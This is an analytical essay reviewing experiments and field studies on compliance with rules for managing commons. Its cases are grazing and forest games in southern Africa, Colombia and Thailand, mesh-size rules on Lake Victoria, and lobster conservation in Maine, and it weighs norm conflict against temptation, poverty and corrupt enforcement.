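The procedure did little to make the difference clear. The experimenter read the rules aloud and handed out a written explanation, which listed the pasture that would be closed in each round. The instructions did not explain how the schedule would affect the grass. The farmers played two or three practice rounds before the game, but none with the new rules. They also could not discuss the rules before voting, when a neighbour's question about what happens if five herds share one pasture might have changed some votes.

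Apart from any misunderstanding, some farmers may have picked rotation because they could not reject all three rules and liked the other two even less. The quota had a poor reputation. People in both areas, especially southern Namibia, had long resisted fees and limits on livestock, and a large herd brings status as well as income. The researchers' account is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody asked the participants why they voted as they did.

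The quota's unpopularity also complicates the idea that a good rule is one that fits local norms. The farmers seem to have held at least two norms that applied to the quota, which fit their belief that one should not ruin good pasture but violated their belief that nobody should tell a farmer how many animals to keep.

### How far norm conflict explains the breaches

The conserving groups broke the rotation rule about 61 times in 350 decisions. Only about a third of those breaches involved grazing a bad, closed pasture while a good one was open, the pattern that best fits norm conflict.

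Temptation can explain few of the other breaches. Breaking the rotation rule raised a farmer's expected earnings, from 3 tokens to 6.7, only when the open pasture was bad and the closed one good. This happened in 2.5% of cases, always in conserving groups. Farmers broke the rule in about 23% of these cases, or roughly four times.

More than half of the breaches therefore happened in other conditions, which the paper does not report. Some may still reflect the norm. For example, when both pastures were good, a farmer who moved to the closed one took pressure off the open one, at an expected cost of 1.3 tokens. When both were bad, a breach cost only half a token, so carelessness or misreading the schedule could explain it. In the conserving groups, 57% of all breaches were at light intensity, which earns less than heavy grazing. That fits restraint better than greed, though some of these breaches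 could also have been mistakes.

A more serious problem is that comparing people with a strong norm to people with a weak one is almost the same as comparing Namibians to South Africans. All seven conserving groups that chose rotation were Namibian, and six of the seven others were South African. The analysis of individuals did not control for country.

The countries differ in other relevant ways. Vollan and colleagues cite the 2008 Afrobarometer opinion survey, where 47% of respondents from the Namibian study region disagreed that people must obey the law, compared with 15% from the South African one. Only 26% of the Namibian respondents wanted to choose leaders through regular, open and honest elections, compared with 100% of the South Africans (a figure that suggests a very small sample). Perhaps the Namibians felt less bound by rules or votes.

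If the conserving groups had a general disrespect for rules, they should have broken the other rules more often as well. Yet these groups, nearly all of them Namibian, seem to have broken the lottery and quota rules less often than the others did. A conflict between rotation and a norm about pasture would explain that reversal better than general disrespect would. This is the strongest argument for the researchers' interpretation, but it depends on seven lottery groups and three quota groups, so two or three unusual groups could account for much of the difference. The significance tests also treat hundreds of decisions as independent, although farmers in the same group faced the same pastures and reacted to one another.

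A related experiment suggests that people also break rules other than rotation even when this lowers their expected earnings. For *The influence of collective property rights on grazing management*, Vollan, Prediger and Frölich played nearly the same game in 2008 with 60 people in another part of southern Namibia. After ten rounds without a rule, the researchers assigned two members of each group to one pasture and three to the other, without a vote. Participants broke this rule in 13% of cases. Even when their own pasture was good, those assigned to the three-person pasture went to the forbidden one 12% of the time, although they could expect at most 6.4 tokens there, compared with 8 if they stayed.

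The researchers attribute some of this rule-breaking to spite, since the rule gave two people a roomier pasture that the others could ruin. Spite is less likely to explain breaches of the rotation rule, which treated everyone alike. Still, the 17% rate under rotation looks less remarkable beside the 13% rate under a rule that did not force anyone to wear out the last good pasture.

The 13% does not measure how people behave without a vote, because the rule was different, bad pastures paid less and inspections were more frequent. To find the effect of voting, the researchers would have needed groups with an imposed rotation rule. Without them, the experiment shows that a vote did not secure full compliance, but not whether farmers would have broken an imposed rule more or less often. Vollan (2008), in *Socio-ecological explanations for crowding-out effects from economic field experiments in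 southern Africa*, gives some reason to expect that they would have broken it more often. In experiments in the same two countries, he found that outside intervention could weaken people's willingness to cooperate, depending on whether they saw it as controlling or supportive, how much say they had and how much they trusted one another.

The researchers wrote the three rules that farmers voted on, so even the voted rules came partly from outside. Vollan and colleagues suspect that the conserving groups, which had managed fairly well, resented having to adopt any formal rule. If so, the problem was the procedure as much as a conflict over grazing. An option to reject all three rules would have helped to distinguish the two.

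Habit is another possible explanation. Farmers who always keep something in reserve might have carried on doing so without thinking the rule was wrong. The game lasted only ten rounds after the vote, too few to show whether they would have adjusted eventually. Interviews after the last round could have helped distinguish habit from norm conflict.

Falk and colleagues conclude from their work in southern Namibia that formal rules should start from existing moral and social norms, which take more effort to establish than formal rules but less to apply. A later field trial suggests that better cooperation may not be enough to restore the land. In *Cooperation in the Commons*, Coppock, Crowley and colleagues evaluated a four-year programme that supported communities in managing Namibia's communal rangelands. The programme brought large and lasting improvements on eight of thirteen social and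 behavioural measures, but the condition of the land either did not improve or got worse. One reason may be that the communities could not keep out herds belonging to people who had not joined, a problem the five players in the grazing game did not face.

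## Forest rules chosen by villagers in Colombia and Thailand

Vollan and colleagues borrowed their grazing game from a larger project in Colombia and Thailand, where villagers also played a game about cutting down an imaginary forest. Players in the forest game earned money by breaking the rule they had chosen, whereas most of the Namibian farmers who broke theirs lost money. The breaches in the forest game are therefore harder to interpret, because players may have broken the rule for the money. But the six villages had very different experiences of government, and the researchers returned a year later to ask about those experiences.

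Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues describe the forest game in *Breaking the elected rules in a field experiment on forestry resources* (2013). In 2007 they ran it with 120 villagers, 20 from each of three villages in Colombia and three in Thailand. In each country, one village lived mainly from fishing, one from a forest and one from irrigated farming. In 2008 they repeated it with 40 university students in Bogotá and Bangkok, bringing the total to 32 groups of five. A session took about three hours and typically paid a villager one or two days' wages, so the stakes were higher than in the grazing game.

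### The forest and the three rules

The forest started with 100 trees, each worth one token. In every round, each player could take up to five trees, though the limit fell once fewer than 25 were left. After the harvest, one new tree grew for every ten that remained. Players knew who was in their group but could not talk, and they learned only how many trees the group had taken in total.

If everyone takes the maximum, the group cuts 25 trees in each of the first four rounds and 15 in the fifth. The group has then earned 115 tokens, and one tree is left, which nobody may take. A group can earn up to 165 tokens if it takes about ten trees a round for the first five rounds and more after that.

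As in the grazing game, the players voted privately on three rules after ten rounds and then played ten more. The forest game's second ten rounds began with a new forest of 100 trees.

- The lottery picked two players in each round who could harvest.
- Rotation gave pairs of players their turn in a fixed order, starting with A and B, then C and D, then E and A.
- The quota let everyone harvest in every round, but only two trees each.

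The chance of an inspection was again one in six, but the penalty was heavier. Anyone caught breaking the rule had to return what they had taken and pay three more tokens.

### What a breach was worth

Under rotation, a player who has to wait for his turn earns nothing in that round. If he takes five trees anyway, he has a one-in-six chance of losing eight tokens (the five trees and the fine of three). His expected gain is

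5 − 8/6 ≈ 3.7 tokens.

The same calculation applies to the lottery. Under the quota, a player who takes five trees instead of two gains three trees and faces the same expected penalty, so he ends up about 1.7 tokens ahead on average. Breaking the rotation rule would have been unprofitable only if the inspector had come in more than five rounds out of eight, or if the fine had been over 25 tokens instead of 3. Janssen and colleagues kept inspections rare because outside inspectors seldom visit real forests.

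Counting the future harvest makes little difference. A tree that grows by 10% a round becomes about 2.4 trees after nine rounds, and each player's equal share of that is less than half a tree. Taking the tree at once is worth about 0.7 tokens even after the expected penalty.

The rules were also a poor way for the group to make money. If all five players obeyed, they would together earn 100 tokens in ten rounds and leave about 70 trees standing, which were worth nothing to them once the game ended. Five selfish players with no rule would earn 115. If the players ignored the rotation rule, they could expect 96 after penalties, so full obedience would earn each of them less than one extra token. The researchers calculate that a group could expect 144 by following the rotation rule for six rounds and then cutting as much as possible in the last four. The rules make more sense for real forests,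 which don't end after ten rounds.

### How often the groups broke their rules

With a rule in place, the average stock rose from 35 trees to 50, while the average group's earnings fell from 125 tokens to 113. Penalties and smaller harvests both lowered earnings. But the groups still earned more than the 100 tokens they would have made by obeying the rule, so breaking it did not cause the loss.

The table shows the average number of trees standing during each half of the game and how often players broke the rule. For rotation and the lottery, a breach means harvesting out of turn; for the quota, it means taking more than two trees.

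| | Rules chosen by the four groups | Trees without a rule | Trees with a rule | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, fishing village | 3 rotation, 1 lottery | 41 | 46 | 83% |
| Colombia, forest village | 3 rotation, 1 lottery | 38 | 55 | 80% |
| Colombia, irrigation village | 4 rotation | 29 | 43 | 70% |
| Colombia, students | 2 rotation, 2 quota | 25 | 41 | 49% |
| Thailand, fishing village | 3 rotation, 1 lottery | 37 | 56 | 65% |
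| Thailand, forest village | 3 rotation, 1 quota | 35 | 61 | 43% |
| Thailand, irrigation village | 3 rotation, 1 lottery | 36 | 60 | 48% |
| Thailand, students | 3 quota, 1 lottery | 40 | 41 | 44% |

The breach rate is a poor indicator of how many trees were left standing. Players in the Colombian forest village broke their rules 80% of the time, compared with 44% for the Bangkok students. Yet the village players had far more trees standing than before, while the students had hardly any more than before.

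One reason is that taking a single tree out of turn counts as a breach, just as taking five does. The researchers' regression showed that players took about 1.8 fewer trees when it was not their turn than when it was. In the 19 village groups that chose rotation, the average harvest per player fell from 3.4 trees to 2.9 while the forest still had at least 25 trees. It would have fallen to 2 if everyone had obeyed the rule. Many villagers seem to have responded to the rule by cutting fewer trees out of turn rather than none.

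The students' lower breach rates are also hard to compare with the villagers' because five of the eight student groups chose the quota, while only one of the 24 village groups did. A player gained less than half as much by breaking the quota as by breaking the rotation rule, and the quota never required anyone to go without a harvest. Colombian and Thai villagers can be compared more fairly, since ten of the twelve groups in Colombia and nine of the twelve in Thailand chose rotation.

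### Trust in neighbours

Janssen and colleagues expected people who trusted their neighbours to cooperate more, because they would expect others to cooperate too. They asked each player how much they agreed with six statements about their village, including one about whether someone would help look for a lost pig or chicken, and combined the answers into a trust score between 0 and 1.

As expected, Thai villagers with higher scores broke the rotation rule less often, but Colombian villagers with higher scores broke it more often. The effects are large. A score 0.1 higher is associated with roughly double the odds of a breach in Colombia and more than 40% lower odds in Thailand. The researchers found the same pattern when they included all 32 groups, and partial support for it in the fishing and irrigation games they ran in the same villages. However, the rotation estimates come from only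 50 Colombians and 45 Thais, each of whom made about six decisions out of turn.

The paper's description of the trust score also conflicts with its findings. It gives 1 point for strong disagreement with a statement and 4 for strong agreement. The formula then adds the points for the two distrustful statements and subtracts those for the four trusting ones. Calculated that way, someone who trusts everybody scores 0 and someone who trusts nobody scores 1, which would reverse both findings. Most likely, the paper misdescribes the points and strong agreement counted as 1. That would fit the Colombian irrigation village, which has the lowest score (0.48) and whose residents described their community as selfish in interviews. If the printed description is right, though, the surprising result is in Thailand and the Colombian one needs no special explanation.

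### What the researchers learned a year later

When the researchers returned, they discussed the results with the villagers, interviewed some of them and asked them to redesign the game to resemble their own fishery, forest or irrigation system.

In the Colombian forest village, people hold the land under a collective title and are used to making their own rules. They thought it acceptable to follow only their own rules, and nobody suffered socially or financially for breaking an outsider's. Residents of the irrigation village had organised and built their own aqueduct after a severe drought. They said the rules in the game seemed imposed from outside, even though they had voted on them. In the fishing village, national park authorities regulated the fishery, and fishermen gave little weight to rules made without consulting them. They also tended to justify breaking formal rules by citing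 their households' needs.

Janssen and colleagues conclude that the Colombian villagers saw the rules in the game as outsiders' rules, which local norms allowed them to ignore. The villagers could vote, but only for one of three rules that the researchers had written. Trust made the chosen rule easier to break, because a villager who trusted his neighbours could be confident that they would not hold it against him.

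In two of the Thai villages, people got on better with the authorities. The forest villagers obeyed a national ban on cutting trees, and when they redesigned the game they proposed a sanction for taking too much. The irrigation farmers negotiated with local government agencies over water. There, trusting one's neighbours could mean expecting them to obey the rules.

This case combines weak ownership with temptation. The norm permitted people to ignore outsiders' rules, which removed the guilt and disapproval that might have kept a Colombian villager from harvesting out of turn, and the expected gain of 3.7 tokens gave him a reason to do it. This is not quite norm conflict, because the norm did not make it wrong to obey the rules, and a villager who waited for his turn offended nobody.

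The rotation rule may also have conflicted with players' norms. It left three of the five players with nothing in each round, which people who put household needs first might have thought wrong. Players who harvested out of turn took reduced amounts, which would fit this explanation but would also fit a wish to limit the damage. The researchers do not report asking about this.

The researchers had predicted that trust would increase cooperation everywhere. They arrived at their explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment did not test it. The explanation is also flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. The Thai fishing village had the highest trust score of all (0.69) and the most breaches of the three Thai villages. Its residents distrusted government rules, and the researchers suggest that, as in Colombia, they trusted one another not to punish breaches. Predicting whether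 trust will lead to obedience or defiance requires knowing how people regard outsiders, but the trust score covered only fellow villagers. Janssen and colleagues recommend measuring trust in outsiders in future experiments.

In *Context matters to explain field experiments*, Castillo, Bousquet and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion about the fishing villages. They found that trust among fishermen is not enough to sustain a fishery if they have little trust in the outsiders who make and enforce the rules. This finding comes from the same project and also relies on interviews and role-playing games in the villages, so it is not independent confirmation.

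### Temptation

Temptation explains why so many players broke the rules, but not why Colombian villagers broke them more often than Thai villagers, since a breach paid the same number of tokens in both countries. It also doesn't explain why villagers complied in 17% to 57% of cases, because players who cared only about tokens would have broken the rules every time. Some villagers may have needed the money more than others or worried more about the inspector.

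In Thailand, groups that played later in the series broke the rotation rule more often, with the odds rising by about 18% from one session to the next. The researchers suspect that later players had heard about the game from earlier ones. If they had heard that the inspector rarely came, the expected penalty would have seemed smaller. In Colombia, the order of the sessions made no clear difference, though breach rates there were 70% or more, which left less room for an increase.

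### Crowding out

Crowding out occurs when an outside rule, fine or payment weakens people's willingness to act for the good of others. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) reported a case from three rural areas of Colombia. Villagers played a game in groups of eight, in which they each chose how many months a year, from 0 to 8, to spend gathering firewood, which damaged their water quality. The group did best if everyone spent one month, but purely selfish players would each have spent six. Without a rule, the average was about 4.4 months.

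The experimenters then gave five of the groups a quota of one month, without a vote. Each player had a one-in-16 chance of being audited in each round, and an audited player lost 100 points for every month over the quota. In the first round with the quota, the average fell below two months. By the last three rounds it had risen to 4.1 months, which was not statistically different from the average just before the quota.

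Cardenas and colleagues also compared each choice with the one that would have earned that player the most, given what the others did. Just before the quota, players were gathering wood for about 3.5 months less than the most profitable amount, but by the end the gap was only 1.7 months. The penalty had made it less profitable to gather a lot of wood, so the same amount of gathering now showed less restraint. One of the five groups became much more restrained, while the other four ended up acting almost exactly as selfish players would.

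Breaches in the forest game were common from the first round after the vote and stayed common, and the average harvest fell. Janssen and colleagues therefore reject crowding out as the cause, because it should have produced either compliance that started high and then declined, or larger harvests than players had taken without a rule. They suggest that some players never intended to comply.

The researchers are probably right, but their design cannot rule out some loss of goodwill. Players were already cutting less as the first ten rounds went on, perhaps because they were learning, and every group played the second ten rounds under a rule. Practice alone might have reduced the harvest enough to hide such a loss. The experiment also cannot show whether the vote protected players from crowding out, as the researchers had expected, because no group had a rule imposed on it.

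Outside rules do not always have this effect. In *Experimental tests of tropical forest conservation measures*, Handberg and Angelsen found that government-style regulation was as effective as community management at getting forest users in Tanzania to act more for the common good.

### Voting on a list that outsiders wrote

The researchers based the three rules on those that field studies most often find among people who share resources. The rules were therefore realistic in general, but not designed for any of the six villages. Villagers chose from similar lists in the project's other two games, whose results Cardenas, Janssen and Bousquet report in *Dynamics of Rules and Resources*. In the fishing game, the rules made no significant difference to how hard people fished. In the irrigation game, average earnings fell from 17.4 tokens a round to 15.3, although players downstream received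 a fairer share of the water.

The forest game did not compare groups given a rotation rule from an outsider's list with groups that wrote the same kind of rule themselves, so it did not test whether the source of a rule matters. An experiment in Tanzania tested part of this question by comparing groups that voted on an outsider's list with groups that had no vote. In *No sense of ownership in weak participation* (Handberg 2018), villagers harvested paper trees in groups of eight. Some groups voted on whether to sell half their forest or receive a payment for every tree they left standing. Others received the payment without a vote.

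The vote made no detectable difference. Players who had voted harvested at a rate of 31%, and those who had not at 33%, compared with 57% in groups that received no payment. All the groups had three minutes to talk, so discussion gave the voters no advantage. But 175 of the 192 voters chose the payment, which suggests that the alternative was not a serious option, and Handberg describes this form of participation as weak. The result also concerns a payment that people could forgo rather than a rule they could break.

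Fuller participation may have a larger effect. *Participatory policies and intrinsic motivation to conserve forest commons* (2022) describes a forest game with 160 people in the Brazilian Amazon, some of whom lived in communities that could take part in a programme to develop sustainable livelihoods. Taking part in the programme, which included decision making, skills training and exchanges of knowledge, increased cooperation in the game. Because participants got much more than a say in the rules, the increase may not have come from the decision making.

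The villagers in the forest game may also have broken their rule because they could not communicate. They chose it without talking, then played ten rounds in which they could not agree to keep it or ask their neighbours why they were breaking it. In the firewood experiment, nine groups had no quota but could talk for three minutes between rounds. Their average fell from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed there, and by the end they were earning about 26% more than the groups with the quota. In *A multimethod approach to study the governance of social-ecological systems*, Janssen, Bousquet and Ostrom (2011) conclude from the whole project that good management depends more on whether people can communicate than on which rule they choose. They also cite one of their laboratory studies, in which it made no significant difference whether the players had chosen the rule or the experimenters had imposed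 it.

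## Fishery rules on Lake Victoria and in Maine

People who fish for a living talk every day, and a rule about nets or traps affects their families' earnings for years, whereas the villagers in the forest game could not talk to one another and their imaginary forest lasted only one session. On Lake Victoria, many fishers break gear rules that their own elected leaders are supposed to enforce. In Maine, lobster fishermen came to follow a conservation measure that an earlier generation had largely ignored.

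### Beach management units

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda share Lake Victoria. Eggert and Lokina (2008), in *Regulatory Compliance in Lake Victoria Fisheries*, describe the minimum mesh size as the most important restriction on fishing there. At the time of their study, Tanzania required a mesh of at least five inches in gill nets for Nile perch and tilapia, and at least 10 millimetres in nets for dagaa, a much smaller fish. Finer nets catch more fish now but leave fewer for everyone later.

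Luo fishers in Kenya once limited access to fishing grounds by clan and kinship, according to *Conservation, threats and regulations*. The colonial government imposed a minimum mesh size of five inches in 1933, but nobody had the job of enforcing it until 1947. Lwenya, Abila and colleagues report that Kenyan officials continued to make rules without consulting fishers long after independence.

In the late 1990s, the three governments began to set up beach management units because they could not afford to enforce the rules alone and donors wanted change. Each unit brings together the people who make a living from the fish landed at one beach, including crew, boat owners and traders. Ogwang, Medard and colleagues write in *Guidelines for beach management units (BMUs) on Lake Victoria* that the units are meant to let fishers manage their own affairs more directly.

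Etiegni, Kooy and Irvine (2019), in *Promoting Social Accountability for Equitable Fisheries Within Beach Management Units*, examined how far four Kenyan units promoted social accountability. Between June 2013 and August 2014 they interviewed 52 people, 32 of them fisherfolk and the rest unit leaders, chiefs, village heads and fisheries officers. They also read the units' documents and held a discussion on each beach without the leaders.

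Members pay a registration fee, and only registered members can vote. They elect an executive of nine to fifteen people, at least three of them women. Candidates need nominations from ten fisherfolk, must be able to read and write, and must not have fished illegally. In practice, money and family strongly influenced who was elected. All four chairpersons owned boats, and most leaders came from the largest clans. Fishers and traders said that boat owners bought votes in election years by paying other people's registration fees. Most fisherfolk work for a boat owner, so they are unlikely to stand against one.

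Members vote on by-laws for the beach, which cover matters such as handling fish, registering members and fining people for fighting or stealing gear. The rules on nets and fishing methods come from the national Fisheries Act. Each unit is also supposed to write a management plan for its own waters, but none of the four had done so. Instead, they had copied some of the state's rules into their by-laws.

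On paper, members had adopted some of the gear rules themselves. But 96% of the people interviewed understood that the government makes the rules for managing the fishery, and one boat owner said that "fishing rules are government rules". Members of a beach unit could add the state's mesh rule to their by-laws but could not choose a different one, whereas villagers in the forest game could at least choose among three rules that outsiders had written.

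### Leaders who own illegal nets

Unit leaders can confiscate illegal gear and arrest the people using it, but they must hand offenders over to fisheries officers, who take them to court. Three-quarters of the fisherfolk said leaders dealt with most cases themselves. Leaders receive no salary, and some admitted to the researchers that they shared out the fines.

Fishers also described favouritism. One said a chairperson would ignore a relative's illegal net but confiscate a stranger's. Another said his chairperson owned four beach seines, which are banned nets that crews haul in from the shore. On his beach, the researchers noticed that many of the seines disappeared just before a government inspection and that most came back afterwards. Leaders had warned people close to them that the inspection was coming.

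A chairperson who spares his cousin may feel that reporting family is wrong. If so, his duty to enforce the rules conflicts with a norm, but that norm is about loyalty to relatives, not how to fish. Loyalty cannot explain why he owns illegal nets himself. Temptation is the simpler explanation, especially since he hears about inspections in advance.

Members have little power to correct this between elections. Only the chairperson can call an assembly meeting, and although the regulations require four a year, only two of the four units had held even one. One boat owner said that if members asked about money, leaders might accuse them of illegal fishing.

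The evidence comes mainly from what members said about their leaders on four beaches where people were willing to take part. The leaders disputed some of it. One chairperson said he could decide nothing without the assembly, and a treasurer said anybody could inspect the accounts, though he declined to show them to the researchers. But Nunan, Salehe and colleagues found corruption more widely, in all three countries, and it discouraged units from enforcing the rules and fishers from buying legal gear.

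### Who breaks the mesh rule

Between April and June 2003, Eggert, Lokina and staff from Tanzania's fisheries research institute interviewed 459 skippers on 22 beaches about their own violations, promising them anonymity. Of the skippers, 45% said they had never used an illegal mesh in the previous year, 47% had used one in some months, and 8% had used one in at least eleven months. This last group accounted for about 30% of all violations.

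The skippers saw little risk of punishment. On average, they put the chance of detection at 37%, of arrest if detected at 58%, of going to court if arrested at 50%, and of conviction in court at 65%. Multiplied together, these give

0.37 × 0.58 × 0.50 × 0.65 ≈ 0.07,

or a 7% chance of detection and punishment.

Eggert and Lokina use a model in which remorse makes illegal income worth less to the person who earns it. The amount of illegal income that a fisher chooses is

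V = (1 − δ − pF′) / (Aσ²).

δ is the share of each illegal shilling's value that the fisher loses to remorse, p is the chance of punishment, and F′ is the increase in the penalty for each additional illegal shilling. The denominator combines his dislike of risk (A) with how risky illegal fishing is (σ²). He breaks the rule only if δ + pF′ is less than 1. If the penalty rises by three shillings for every illegal shilling and the chance of punishment is 7%, pF′ is 0.21, so only a fisher who loses at least 79% of the value to remorse will obey.

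In the model, δ is assumed to be greater than zero, so a fisher may feel bad about breaking the rule but never about obeying it. Norm conflict would require a negative δ, for instance if a skipper thought it shameful to use a net that left his crew with too little to take home. The survey included a question about whether other fishers considered violations wrong, but it seems to have had none about whether anyone considered compliance wrong, so it could miss a norm conflict.

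Skippers who thought enforcement in their area was adequate were 13 percentage points more likely to have never broken the rule, while those who thought it mainly benefited a few well-established fishers were 17 points less likely. The more violations a skipper thought others committed, the more likely he was to break the rule himself. Other fishers' disapproval of violations made no detectable difference.

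Nor did an active beach management unit, or the belief that the authorities had considered fishers' views when designing the rule. This is evidence against a simple ownership explanation, although having their views considered gives fishers much less say than a vote would. The Tanzanian units had no legal authority and could only report offenders to officials. They may have done better with other rules, since local officers credited them with reducing fishing with poison and dynamite.

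Skippers who expected to make more money from illegal nets were also more likely to use them. Among skippers who broke the rule in some months, those who targeted Nile perch broke it less often, probably because the export factories wanted fish of the size that legal nets catch. That demand would have given them a reason to obey even without an inspector.

Bribery weakened the law's effect on everyone. All the skippers had been arrested at some time, and 40% had paid a bribe to stay out of court. Among persistent violators, 93% had. But 23% of those who had not broken the rule in the past year had also paid, because they wanted to avoid the trouble of a court case even though they were innocent. A fisher who may have to pay a bribe even when he obeys the law has less to gain from obeying it.

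The survey cannot establish that beliefs caused behaviour, because a skipper who already uses a fine mesh may come to think that the rule is unfair or that everyone else breaks it. Eggert and Lokina consider this unlikely because the skippers spoke so freely about their violations, but the researchers had no official records to check the answers against.

More recent figures suggest that the problem persists. A lake-wide survey in 2016 found that more than 90% of dagaa nets had an illegal mesh size. Daily Monitor's *Why illegal fishing has persisted in Uganda* cites a 2023 report in which Uganda's Auditor General put the illegal share of all fishing gear on the lake at 25%. *The development and effects of the gillnet mesh size regulation* describes how a 2009 directive by the region's ministers raised the minimum mesh size for gill nets from five inches to seven. A fisher who kept using a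 five-inch net he had bought legally could then be breaking the rule.

### How expectations become a norm

If fishers break the rule partly because they expect others to, changing their expectations might change their behaviour. In *The Creation of Social Norms under Weak Institutions*, Diekert, Eymess and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with 588 people from 20 fishing villages on the Tanzanian shore, using an abstract game that did not mention fishing or nets.

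In groups of three, each player received four points and could keep them or put them all into a group account. A contribution earned every member two points, so the contributor lost a net two points and the group gained a net two. Players took part in seven rounds, each time with people they had not been grouped with before.

Before the first round, half the participants heard that many people in an earlier survey had contributed, and half heard that many had kept their points. Both statements were true, because behaviour had varied between villages. In half of the sessions, players could also vote in each round to deny a one-point bonus to everyone in their group who had kept their points, or to everyone who had contributed. The bonus was smaller than the two points a player gained by not contributing, so players still earned more by keeping their points.

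Without the bonus vote, the message made no difference, and cooperation fell by about three percentage points a round. With the vote, cooperation stayed at its starting level, averaging 54% among players who had heard that many people contributed and 42% among those who had heard the opposite. Most players in the first group expected others to cooperate, and most in the second expected them not to.

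Players seldom needed the penalty. Between about 40% and just over half of the votes were for excluding nobody. Diekert and colleagues conclude that the chance to express disapproval mattered more than the lost point. The effect came mainly from people who fished for the same species and were from the same region as most others in their session, and so had more reason to care what the others thought.

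The researchers define a social norm as stable behaviour supported by matching beliefs about other people, so the players who mostly kept their points had a norm too. The same process could keep illegal nets in use on a beach where everyone expects to see them, even if nobody thinks using them is right. Before playing, participants were split almost evenly over whether one should contribute, keep the points or do what others do. The experiment therefore shows how a norm can form where opinion is divided, but not how to replace an established one. The sessions also lasted only about two hours.

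### Lobster notching in Maine

Replacing an established norm took decades in Maine. Female lobsters carry their eggs under their tails for months, and state law has long forbidden the sale of egg-bearing lobsters. In the early twentieth century, many fishermen scrubbed off the eggs and sold the lobsters anyway.

In 1917 Maine began to buy egg-bearing lobsters, punch a hole in their tails and release them. Selling a marked lobster was illegal even when she had no eggs. A V-shaped notch later replaced the hole, and fishermen began to cut it themselves when they caught a female with eggs. The notch protects her between broods until it disappears as she moults and grows.

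The anthropologist James Acheson, who studied Maine's lobster industry for decades, traces the change in attitudes to the collapse of catches in the 1920s and 1930s. Fishermen who had lived through it became more willing to support conservation laws and condemn people who broke them. Notching spread over the following decades, although no law required it. By the later twentieth century, fishermen were defending it against government biologists who doubted its value and preferred a larger minimum size. Interstate regulators made notching compulsory in Maine's inshore waters only in the early 2000s, when it was already customary.

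A fisherman who notches an egg-bearing female gives up little, because he cannot legally sell her. He loses only a few seconds and the small chance of catching her again when she has no eggs. Whoever does catch her then gives up more, because he must throw back a lobster he could otherwise sell. Each fisherman would earn slightly more by keeping notched lobsters while others released them, so Acheson and the economist Roy Gardner analysed the practice as a prisoner's dilemma.

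A fisherman who hauls up a notched female also knows that someone else let her go, and if she is carrying eggs again, he can see the benefit. This may have helped the norm to spread, much as expectations sustained cooperation in the Tanzanian game. On Lake Victoria, a young fish that escapes through a legal net has no mark to show that another fisherman spared it.

There are signs that notching has since weakened. In sampling by Maine's Department of Marine Resources, the share of egg-bearing females with a notch has fallen since the late 2000s. Some fishermen may have stopped bothering, particularly when catches were so large that notching slowed the work. But the share would also fall if more young females were carrying eggs for the first time, since fishermen would have had no reason to notch them before. The decline therefore does not show how many fishermen have abandoned the norm.

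### Voting on trap limits

Maine's trap limits had a more formal origin. A 1995 law divided the coast into zones, eventually seven, each with a council elected by licence holders. A council can propose limits on traps per fisherman, traps per line or fishing hours. If two-thirds of those voting approve, the state's fisheries commissioner can make the proposal a regulation for that zone.

The legislature decided which subjects the zones could vote on, so outsiders wrote this list too. But licence holders could reject a proposal, choose the trap limit themselves and reconsider it later. The Namibian farmers could do none of these things with the rotation rule. Some island communities had already limited their traps before 1995, so other fishermen could judge how limits worked in practice.

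Within a few years, the zones had voted for limits, mostly of 800 traps. The state sells numbered tags for traps, so an officer or neighbour who hauls up a trap can tell whether it is legal. But the limits did not reduce fishing as intended. Acheson found that many fishermen who had used fewer traps increased their number towards the maximum, which the rules allowed, and the total number of traps rose.

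Maine fishermen do not follow every law so willingly. Acheson described how the fishermen of each harbour claim a stretch of sea, although a state licence gives them no such right. They may warn an intruder by tying a knot around his buoy, and if he stays they may cut his traps loose. Cutting another person's gear is a crime, but many fishermen consider it justified and will not report it. Working norms thus conflict with the law even in a community with a good record of conservation. The close relations that help to protect notched lobsters also help to shield people who destroy a stranger's gear.

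### Why the outcomes differ

The table compares the rules by where they came from, who watches, how visible a breach is and what it costs to obey.

| | Mesh rule, Lake Victoria | Notching, Maine | Trap limits, Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | State law, partly copied into by-laws | State programme that fishermen took over, later compulsory | Zone vote under a state law |
| Who watches | Elected leaders, some with illegal nets, and a few officials | Other fishermen, dealers and wardens | Wardens and other fishermen |
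| Visible breach? | Yes, when nets are on the beach | Yes for landing a notched lobster, rarely for failing to notch | Yes, if someone hauls an untagged trap |
| Cost of obeying | A legal net and smaller catches | A few seconds to notch, and the price of each notched lobster thrown back | Fewer traps for the largest operators, little for others |

The mesh rule and the marking of lobsters both began with the state, so a rule's origin does not explain the difference by itself. Maine's fishermen had decades to see how marking worked and accept it as their own, and they adopted it before anyone compelled them to. On Lake Victoria, the beach units took over a rule that many people already broke, and they depended on leaders who profited from breaking it.

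Visibility does not explain the difference in compliance either, because being seen breaking a rule matters only if the people who see it disapprove and can safely object. Anyone walking along a Kenyan beach could see the banned seines, but people who complained had to deal with a chairperson who might own them. A Maine fisherman who fails to notch a female lobster is much harder to catch, since usually only his crew could know.

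Following the rules can be much harder on a household at Lake Victoria than on one in Maine, where a fisherman who throws back one lobster still has the rest of his catch. In Diekert and colleagues' sample, 45% of participants earned less than about $2.20 a day. A family with so little may be unable to buy a legal net or wait for fish stocks to recover. Eggert and Lokina found that skippers who had avoided risk in an earlier experiment tended to be poorer and were more likely to use illegal nets. They suggest that even a cautious person may gamble on an illegal catch when a poor legal one would leave the family below subsistence.

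These comparisons cannot show which difference matters most, because the fisheries differ in nearly everything. Maine has richer households, better-funded enforcement and limits on who may fish, and a lobster usually survives being thrown back. Maine's large catches also do not prove that its norms work. Catches grew several times over after the late 1980s, but the Gulf of Maine was also warming and had lost many of the cod that eat young lobsters. Arnault Le Bris and colleagues modelled the stock in 2018 and concluded that conservation had helped the fishery benefit from favourable conditions, not that it had produced the boom alone. Nobody can observe how catches would have changed if Maine's fishermen had never learned to notch lobsters.

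The Lake Victoria studies provide little direct evidence that norm conflict leads fishers to break rules. Neither Etiegni and colleagues nor Eggert and Lokina identified fishers who broke the mesh rule because they thought obeying it was wrong. Temptation, poverty, expected violations by others and corrupt enforcement can explain most of what they found. A randomised trial could separate some of these causes. *Subsidizing Compliance* (de Silva, 2025) describes one with 799 boat owners in Kenya and Tanzania, which used subsidies to reduce the cost of complying and compared landing sites. If cost is the main obstacle, cheaper legal gear should increase compliance even where enforcement and fishers' expectations about others' compliance stay the same.

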